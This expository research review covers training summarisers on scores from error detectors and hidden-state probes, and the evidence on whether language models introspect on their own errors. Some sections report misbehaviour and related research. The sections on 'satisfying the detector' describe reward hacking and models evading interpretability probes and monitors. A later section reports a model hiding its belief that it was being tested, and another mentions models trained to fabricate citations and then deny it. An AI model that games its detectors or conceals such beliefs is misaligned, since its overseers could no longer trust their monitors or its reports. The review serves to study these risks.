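A detector's score can be used as a training signal, and two studies from 2026 report large reductions in errors from doing this. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting AI models, trained a model on scores from probes, but its task was long factual answers rather than summaries. Seethakantha and colleagues trained a summariser, but their detectors took only text as input. The evidence for training a summariser on scores from probes of its own hidden states is therefore indirect.

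### From choosing layers to giving rewards

PST uses probes only to choose which layers to train. A detector has far more influence if its score becomes a reward, because the score then determines which texts the model learns to write. Suppose a model writes several summaries of an article x, and the detector gives summary s_i a reward r_i. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights θ by

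θ ← θ + η Σ_i (r_i − r̄) ∂log P(s_i | x)/∂θ

where r̄ is the average reward and η is a small step size. If three summaries of the Canberra article score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, training makes the one that scored 0.9 more likely and the one that scored 0.3 less likely. The average one has no effect.

The detector's mistakes do more damage here than in PST. If the detector gives a score of 0.9 to a summary that wrongly says "five weeks", training makes that error more likely. In PST, a probe's mistake can only change which layers are chosen.

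*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, is an early example of this approach. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman penalised a model when a probe detected sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Goodfire's feature rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe Goodfire's method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards. They used Gemma-3-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history.

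The researchers first needed labels for their probes. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, to extract about five million checkable claims from Gemma's answers and check each one twice by web search. Gemini classified 65% of the claims as supported and 23% as unsupported, and could not classify the rest. The researchers then told Gemma which claims looked wrong and asked it to maintain, retract or correct each one. Gemma maintained 39% of the unsupported claims. Gemini judged 69% of Gemma's retractions successful, but only 15% of its attempted corrections.

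These verdicts trained four probes, which locate claims, estimate whether a claim is false, grade corrections and grade retractions. All four are small attention-based networks rather than linear probes, and they read one or two of Gemma's 48 layers. Training then repeats five steps:

1. The model writes an answer to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answer by forced decoding. Using its hidden states, one probe locates the claims and another estimates the probability that each is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go to the next step.
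3. In a separate prompt, the model makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim by maintaining, retracting or correcting it.
4. The frozen copy processes each attempt, and the correction or retraction probe scores it. The original Gemma also checks that the attempt is readable and specific.
5. An update makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

A correction that passes the checks earns a reward of p, the probe's estimate of the probability that it succeeded, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retracting is easier than correcting, so a retraction earns only 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ limited to the same range. The penalty λ starts at 0 and rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of attempts. Maintaining a flagged claim earns no reward.

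In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the right year was 2019. Suppose one attempt gives the right year, and the probe scores it at 0.8, earning it a reward of 0.8. Another retracts the claim and scores 0.9, which earns 0.52 if λ is 0.1. A third keeps 2005 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.44, so training strongly favours the correction, slightly favours the retraction and discourages keeping the date.

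### Where the 58% reduction comes from

After 360 updates, the number of errors fell by 58% on 999 new questions. That figure is for the trained model working together with the probes. As the model writes, the probes flag claims, and the model makes 32 attempts to repair each one. The system finds the most common type of action among these attempts and keeps the highest-scoring attempt of that type, which is called best-of-32 sampling. It inserts the result into the answer, usually after a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", and the model continues writing.

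The error counts below are averages over three runs, calculated from the full results that Prasad and colleagues report.

| Stage | Errors per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections placed in the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting repaired claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 35 points are errors the model no longer makes once its earlier corrections are part of the text. An early correction may stop the model from building on a mistake, or it may make the model more careful in general. The last 13 points come from false claims the model repaired, minus true claims it damaged.

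Much of the improvement doesn't require training. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma made 31% fewer errors. The trained model made about 57% fewer with only one attempt per claim, so training added roughly 25 percentage points, and best-of-32 sampling added one or two more. Without probes running beside it, the trained model made 10% fewer errors, which is the relevant figure for a developer who doesn't want to run them.

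The model corrected or properly retracted only about a third of the errors it wrote. The probes caught 56% of the errors. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

Training also made the model less likely to defend true claims. About 15% of the flags were false alarms, and the original Gemma stood by the claim in roughly a third of these cases, while the trained model almost never did. This is expected, since keeping a claim earned no reward, and it suggests that the model learned to rely on the alarm more than on checking the claim. In about 3% of answers, a wrong retraction derailed the rest of the answer. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail, then denied any knowledge of the case, and then kept retracting whatever it wrote about it.

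Ordinary fine-tuning was less effective than training with probe rewards. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma directly on the corrections and retractions they had used to train the probes. Errors fell by 39% with the probes running, but without them the model was no better than before. They tested only one run, so the exact gap between the two methods is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that the model learned something from the probe rewards that it didn't learn from the examples.

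### Cost and side effects

Probes are an attractive source of rewards because they are cheap. The researchers estimate that scoring the first 300 updates with Gemini and web search would have cost $344,064, at 32,768 attempts per update and $35 per thousand searches. Scoring them with probes cost about $3,818, for 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors.

Those figures exclude the cost of labelling data for the probes. At the same price per search, it would cost roughly $60,000 to check five million claims twice in batches of ten and grade about 660,000 corrections and retractions. Including this cost reduces the saving for a single training run from about ninetyfold to about fivefold, although later runs could reuse the probes.

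The cost argument is even weaker for summaries, because a checker needs only the source, not a web search. FaithLens, the specialised text checker, would produce 9.8 million verdicts for about $800.

Training did little harm elsewhere. On ten standard benchmarks, most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest fall was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The trained model made as many claims per answer as the original when no corrections were inserted, so it hadn't become vaguer. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

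The probes also picked better repairs than Gemma itself did. The researchers had the untrained model try to repair each flagged claim 256 times, then chose among the attempts either by probe score or by Gemma's own rating from 1 to 10. They report that the probes did better by nearly 15 percentage points, though the averages in their full results show 34% of claims properly handled with the probes and 22% with Gemma's ratings, a gap of about 13. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings had made the model fabricate more.

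### How far the result carries over to summaries

Gemini labelled the data that trained the probes and also graded the final answers, so any mistakes it makes consistently would count as successes. The researchers checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, but they don't report how many were wrong. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. It offers customers a platform for training and debugging models (*Build AI models the way you write software*) and advertises the 58% figure on its page *Large Language Models*.

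The task differs from summarising in two ways. Gemma answered from memory, so the probes estimated whether claims were true, not whether a source supported them. Also, the largest share of the reduction came from corrections in the running text, which don't belong in a finished summary. A system could hide these corrections from the reader, but it would need a further step to remove them without leaving gaps. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) is closer to summarising because it uses internal signals to reward a system that answers from retrieved documents.

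### Detectors in the training of summarisers

A May 2026 clinical study by Seethakantha and colleagues used a detector to create training examples rather than to give rewards. *TrueBrief*, from January 2026, describes both a detector and a training method, but the training doesn't use the detector.

| Method | What the detector reads | Its role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's feature rewards | Hidden states of a frozen copy | Its score is the reward |
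| Clinical preference training | The text of the note and the summary | It guides revisions, which become the preferred examples |
| *TrueBrief* | Attention and word probabilities at each layer | None |

In the clinical study, a model summarised notes on a patient's hospital stay, and a detector marked suspicious passages. The model revised them, and the detector checked again. The original and revised summaries then formed a pair for direct preference optimization, with the revised one preferred. The researchers tried two detectors. One was MedCat, an existing tool that links medical terms in the notes and the summary to a database of concepts and checks for mismatches. The other was a language model prompted with clinical annotation guidelines.

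Training Llama-3.1-8B on MedCat's pairs cut its errors from 29 to 15, the 48% fall mentioned earlier. An experiment with revision alone suggests that the detector mattered. Revising without a detector left 31 errors, compared with 25 using MedCat and 22 using the prompted detector. The PST study lacked this kind of comparison for most of its models. However, the researchers report only their best version of the trained model, and the counts are small.

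The benefit also varied between models. Errors fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B. In both cases, a single clinician counted the errors.

After training, unsupported details in the 8B model's summaries fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions of the note stayed at 8. MedCat may be part of the reason, since a summary can mention all the right concepts and still relate them wrongly. But when the untrained model revised its summaries with MedCat's help, only one contradiction remained. So the training pairs probably did include corrected contradictions, and the model failed to learn from them.

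*TrueBrief* creates its training pairs by damaging sound summaries. A language model replaces names and other specific details with false ones, and adds unsupported material as it rewrites one or more sentences. Direct preference optimization then teaches the summariser to prefer the original. The amount of damage affected how faithful the smallest Qwen model became. Its share of supported statements was 0.77 when the pairs combined false details with light rewriting, but 0.71 when they had only false details or combined them with heavy rewriting. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.73. If a faulty summary differs too much from the sound one, the model may learn about style instead of faithfulness.

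The detector in *TrueBrief*, which runs on the finished summariser, scored an F1 of at most 0.45 on RAGTruth's summaries, well below the 0.67 scored by a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that reads text. About two-thirds of the detector's flags were wrong, so it would make a poor reward.

The researchers also conclude that their models are good at detecting errors in their own summaries, with an F1 of 0.81 for the smallest of the three tested and 0.56 for the largest. These scores mostly reflect how often the summaries were faulty. Only the largest model's detector did better than flagging every summary would have. Flagging everything would have scored 0.86 for the smallest model, whose summaries counted as faulty in 76% of cases, and 0.47 for the largest, whose error rate was 31%.

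### Satisfying the detector without becoming more faithful

Training on a detector's score can reduce the errors that the detector catches and leave the rest. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 errors, and training removes 60 of those 80. Detected errors fall by 75%, from 80 to 20, but total errors fall by only 60%, from 100 to 40, because the 20 that the detector missed remain. The gap widens if the model starts making more errors of the kind the detector misses. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, which found that training against a detector can either improve the model or lead it to evade the detector, depending on the set-up.

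This is also why some people objected to Goodfire's work. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually makes the tool useless. If the probes stopped working, developers would lose not only a source of rewards but also a way of checking the model.

Goodfire's main protection is the frozen copy. Because the copy supplies the hidden states, the trained model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by representing a false claim differently inside itself. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web article about the research, argues that changing behaviour turned out to be much easier than changing representations. A detector reading the frozen copy can still misjudge unfamiliar text, so the method also penalises the model for moving too far from the word probabilities of a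 reference model. The reference is the original Gemma for the first 192 updates and a copy of the partly trained model after that. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong review of this debate, cites other experiments in which a stronger penalty of this kind made honest behaviour more likely. Prasad and colleagues concede that longer training might overcome their safeguards.

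A second protection is to use some probes only for monitoring. Goodfire never rewarded the model for lowering the scores of the probes that locate and classify claims. Without inserted corrections, these probes caught 62% of the original model's errors and 61% of the trained model's, with about the same number of false alarms. This is good evidence that they still worked after 360 updates. But they learned from the same grader as the reward probes and read the same layers, so both sets may miss the same errors. The LessWrong review recommends holding back probes trained on different data and at different layers, and training new ones afterwards. A commenter on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* likewise calls a held-out detector the "core load bearing idea".

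Outside grading is the most direct check. Gemini judged Goodfire's results by searching the web, not by reading hidden states, so a model that had only learned to score well on the probes would probably not have received better grades from Gemini. The clinical study has a stronger check, because the clinicians who counted errors worked blind and had no part in producing MedCat's outputs. A developer training a summariser could run a similar check using articles and human labels kept out of training.

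Another option is to confine what a model learns from flagged examples to a separate set of weights and delete those weights after training, instead of penalising the flagged text. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. The method also removed some cheating that the monitors had missed, but only in small models with simple monitors, and the work doesn't concern summaries.

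The danger also depends on how easy it is to earn the reward honestly. The LessWrong review suggests that this was easy in Goodfire's task, since a model can state the facts it knows and admit ignorance about the rest. A summariser can avoid unsupported additions just as easily by leaving them out. Avoiding contradictions is harder because the model has to read the source correctly, and the clinical training failed to reduce these errors.

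## Does a model have special access to its own errors?

There is little evidence that a language model detects errors in its own summaries better than another model reading the same text. A probe works well on a model that didn't write the summary. In small models, hidden states also reveal much more about errors than the models' answers to direct questions. Training can improve those answers, but it may teach a model how settled its answer is rather than whether the answer is right.

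### What self-perception would require

So far, perceiving an error has meant only that a model contains information that distinguishes supported text from unsupported text, which can be true for anyone's summary. To perceive its own errors in a stronger sense, a model would need an advantage over other readers when the text is its own, and the ability to use or report what it detects.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it provides information about internal states more reliably than a third party could with equal or less computation. They tested whether models could introspect on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the models did not meet this definition. A model can seem to know its own temperature, but any reader could guess a high temperature from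 erratic text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, likewise argue that a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing is not an example of introspection.

A fair test for summaries needs two models, A and B, that each write summaries and each process both sets. Let S(r, w) be the AUROC of a detector that uses reader r on summaries by writer w. The advantage on one's own text is

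½[S(A, A) + S(B, B)] − ½[S(A, B) + S(B, A)]

A model can outscore another on its own summaries without special access to its own errors if it is better at detecting errors in general. Suppose A scores 0.86 on its own summaries and 0.83 on B's, while B scores 0.80 on A's summaries and 0.78 on its own. A scores higher than B on both sets. The average is 0.82 for a model's own summaries and 0.815 for the other model's, so the advantage on own text is 0.005.

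### Probing a model that didn't write the text

The October 2026 study *Grounding Probes* measured how well a model's hidden states reveal errors in text that other models wrote. The reading model, called the observer, processes the source, the question and the finished response by forced decoding, and a linear probe reads its hidden states. The study tested four observers: Llama-3.1-8B and the 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models.

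All the responses came from RAGTruth, with 15,090 for training and 2,700 for testing. The test set has equal numbers of summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data, and equal numbers of responses from each of six older models, including GPT-4 and three Llama-2 chat models. A response counted as faulty if annotators had marked any part of it as unsupported, as they had for 34.9% of the test set.

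The probes' overall AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the observer. Summaries were the hardest task for every observer, with AUROCs between 0.770 and 0.838. Still, the probe on the largest observer did much better on summaries than LettuceDetect, a text-only detector trained on the same collection, which scored 0.746.

Pooling the tasks inflates the overall scores. Error rates range from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks, so a detector that used only the task a response came from would score about 0.73. The best probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when it is calculated within each task and then averaged. The probes also did worse on summaries from HaluEval, scoring between 0.643 and 0.704.

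The probe works in three steps:

1. Average the observer's hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of the response, giving a vector h̄.
2. Rescale each number in h̄ by its mean μ and standard deviation σ in the training set, then keep only the 512 directions in which the training examples vary most.
3. Apply an ordinary linear probe to the resulting 512 numbers.

If W is the matrix that picks out those directions, the estimated probability of an error is

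p = sigmoid(w·W((h̄ − μ)/σ) + b)

Averaging matters because an unsupported detail can appear anywhere in a response. In a comparison on 5,000 training texts, averaging raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.12 over using the second-last token. The last token before the response gave only 0.52. This is oddly low, because the task should be easy to identify from the prompt, and knowing the task alone would give about 0.73 on the test set. Perhaps these 5,000 texts came mostly from one task. If so, the chosen layer may suit that task best.

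The best layer was just past the middle of each model, and using the last layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. The researchers searched only the upper half of each model, and the best layer for Llama was the earliest they tried.

Without the limit of 512 directions, a probe has between 2,048 and 5,120 weights and can memorise its training set. One such probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 in training, but these probes scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. A stronger penalty on large weights also solved the problem and gave slightly higher test scores than the limit did, so the probe needs some restriction, but not necessarily this one.

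### Why this weakens the case for self-perception

None of the observers wrote any of the responses, so their success can't come from access to their own errors. The signal also doesn't seem to be specific to individual writers. The researchers retrained the probe with one writer left out, and also removed the test sources from its training data because all six models had responded to every source. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, and the researchers put the possible drop at about 0.02.

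A probe on the writer's own hidden states could still do better, but *Grounding Probes* didn't test one. On responses by Llama-2-13B-chat, the observer probe scored 0.916, while ReDeEP, which uses the writer's own internals, scored 0.824. This isn't a fair comparison because ReDeEP relies much less on labelled examples. The closest direct comparison is by CH-Wang and colleagues, who found no significant difference between the Llama-2 model that wrote their summaries and two other sizes of the model that had only processed them.

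A model probably has little advantage over an outside reader in detecting errors in its own summaries, because faithfulness depends on how the summary compares with the article, and the reader has both. If a model wrote that Canberra's light rail would close for five weeks, it may have given "five" a low probability, but a reader who finds "three weeks" in the article can spot the error without knowing that. Special access would matter more for explaining why the model wrote "five", which a reader can't work out from the two texts.

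### Asking the same model in words

The researchers also asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported by the source, and used its probability of "yes" as the score. The Qwen models had AUROCs between 0.661 and 0.728, rising with size, and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.418. The probes scored at least 0.166 higher for the same four models. Even the best model's answers were no better at identifying responses with unsupported content than knowing which task a response came from.

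A verdict can therefore omit a lot of information that the hidden states contain. The smallest Qwen model almost never said "yes", which gave it an F1 of 0.239, but this reluctance doesn't fully explain the gap because AUROC depends only on how the responses rank. Goodfire found a similar gap when Gemma judged its own work, where probes chose better repairs than Gemma's ratings did.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The researchers tried only one prompt, without adapting it to any model, and they treat the verdict scores as a lower bound. Llama scored below chance, and reversing its answers would have given 0.582, which suggests that something about the prompt skewed its answers. Part of the gap also comes from extra training, because the probes learned from 15,090 labelled responses what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported, while the models answered without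 examples.

A fairer comparison would train the model's verdicts on the same labels as the probe. FaithLens's fine-tuning greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, but fine-tuning can add new abilities, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model had the information before fine-tuning.

### Larger models and reasoning

The gap narrows slowly with size alone, from 0.218 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.166 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Much larger models such as GPT-5.2 give good verdicts without special training, but outsiders can't read GPT-5.2's hidden states to check whether a probe would find more than its verdicts show.

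Reasoning before answering helps too, at least with false facts. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had each of three models paraphrase true sentences and then change one detail in each. In one example, the model changed the musician Paul Mounsey's nationality from Scottish to Irish. Each model then judged both the paraphrases and the altered sentences, either directly or after reasoning step by step.

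| Model | Errors caught, direct answer | Errors caught, with reasoning | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 78.9% |

Precision hardly changed, so the models weren't just flagging more statements as errors. The extra text probably lets a model recall a fact before it commits to an answer. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught over 80% of the errors about geography and companies but under 40% of those about people and entertainment, and it did better on well-known subjects.

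These models are old, and the test doesn't involve summaries. The models wrote the errors on request, but Kadotani and colleagues argue that they resemble natural errors because a model asked to fill in the missing detail produced the same false detail 3.17% of the time, compared with 0.775% by chance. The model still wrote something else about 97% of the time. No other model judged the same sentences, so the results can't show that a model judges its own text better than another model would. Reasoning might help more with summaries, because the model could look up each claim in the article instead of relying on memory.

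### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Models may be able to learn to report their errors well, even if they don't by default. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic.

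The researchers compared each estimate with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on a single option, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − H/log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three would almost always give the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

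Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and the answers were practically unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the models' confidence estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. But these estimates came from a linear probe on the model's final layer, fitted together with a LoRA adapter. The models didn't learn to state their confidence in words, and they could no longer answer the questions with the adapter in place.

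The models were trained to estimate their accuracy, but their estimates often followed consistency more closely. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on medical questions, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high estimates to many questions that it reliably got wrong. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their estimates again followed consistency.

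Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person knowledge, because it draws on a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, since an outside observer could also learn from past results which topics a model is good at. On this reading, the model has special access to its own consistency but not to its errors. The timing supports this distinction, because consistency tracking appeared early in training and accuracy tracking appeared later. Accuracy tracking also stayed close to the training questions.

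The study used small models and no source texts, so its results may not apply to summaries. If they did, training would help a model detect mistakes it makes inconsistently, but not those it makes nearly every time. A model that nearly always misread "three weeks" as "five weeks" would be highly consistent, so its estimate would not flag the error. The article would still contain evidence of the mistake, which a multiple-choice question without a passage would not.

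*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (November 2026) tested more directly whether a model learns anything special from its own record. It trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to predict their accuracy on kinds of question left out of training. Each model learned its general level of accuracy from its own results, but it learned no more about which kinds of question were hard for it than it did from another model's results, because most of the difficulty was common to all the models.

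### Training a model to admit mistakes

A model predicts its accuracy before it answers, but admits a mistake afterwards. Admissions are hard to interpret because training can make a model more willing to admit faults without making it better at recognising them. Goodfire's training, for example, made its model less likely to defend true claims. Training can also make a model less willing to admit faults, as when Cooney and colleagues taught models to fabricate citations and deny having done so.

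To measure recognition, researchers would have to ask a model about sound and faulty summaries equally often and count false alarms as well as missed errors. If a model reports an error in 90% of its faulty summaries but also in 80% of its sound ones, its balanced accuracy is only 0.55. The test should also have a second model judge the same summaries, because a good score could come from reading the article carefully.

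### The wider evidence on introspection

Some experiments suggest that models have special access to facts about themselves, though none of those below concerns errors in summaries. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they would respond), and that this ability emerges without explicit training.

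Other tests have found no such advantage. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. This resembles the gap between verdicts and hidden states, because the model's answers did not specifically reflect its own probabilities.

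The best-known positive result comes from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The method behind it dates to 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Researchers find a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and add it to a model's hidden states while the model handles an unrelated request. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because the researchers choose the concept, they know what a correct report would be.

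Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that models sometimes detected and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, though Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In an experiment closer to perceiving errors, some models could tell their own outputs from words that researchers had inserted into their responses, apparently by recalling what they had intended to write. A summariser with this ability might notice that it had not meant to write "five weeks". But if it had misread the article, "five weeks" would match its intention, so this ability would not reveal the error.

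A model can also detect an injected concept while its output denies that it noticed anything. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found this in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where clear signs of detection appeared in the inner layers but faded in the final ones. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a better prompt can sometimes draw out much more of the information inside a model. Better prompts might also improve a model's verdicts on summaries, but an injected concept is a far cruder disturbance than a wrong number.

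Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that detecting an injection isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and it must come from a representation about another representation. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden states became unusually large. It would catch many injections without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

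Their experiment added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without any direct change to its hidden states. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may only have been detecting that something was odd. However, the researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. Detecting oddness also doesn't explain how the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested could identify, somewhat better than chance, which of nine concepts had been injected.

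Another test by Singh and colleagues is more relevant to summaries, because the supplied text conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. In an earlier study, models received text contradicting a fact they had learned, such as a claim that France's capital is Rome, and then predicted how strongly each belief was represented in their own layers, using three categories. They were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes were right 50% to 57% of the time, so the models' success didn't require access to their own states.

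*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection, repeats the experiments on a wide range of models, and tests explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge, which generally weakens the case for introspection. However, models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI systems, which would hide a real ability. Outsiders can't examine the most plausible candidates for introspection, so Shiller puts the burden of proof on the companies that can.

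### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers with access to a model's hidden states don't have to rely on what the model reports. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained two copies of a language model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy turns a hidden state into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the difference between the original and rebuilt states. The description has to carry information about the hidden state, or the second copy couldn't rebuild it.

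A probe detects only what its labels define, whereas such a description can include something nobody thought to look for. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), may explain why models leave so much unreported. It found that a model can report and reason with only a privileged set of its representations, and that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If the comparison between a summary and its source usually stays in the automatic processing, a probe could read it even when the model's verdict doesn't reflect it. That would fit the results of *Grounding Probes*, but it is a conjecture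 until someone looks for faithfulness errors in both the reportable representations and the automatic processing.

The monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models already use tools that translate hidden states into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), an account of his team's work, Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. He adds that demand for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less.

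Such a tool might describe the hidden state at "five" in the Canberra summary as a guess, a misreading or a detail taken from the article. That would help to separate kinds of error that a faithfulness probe does not distinguish. But the description is itself a kind of summary of the hidden state, and it can contain unsupported claims. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the hidden state, so the first copy can add a false detail without reducing the reward if the second copy ignores it. A researcher would have to test the description, for instance by changing the article to say "five weeks" and checking whether the description changes as it should.
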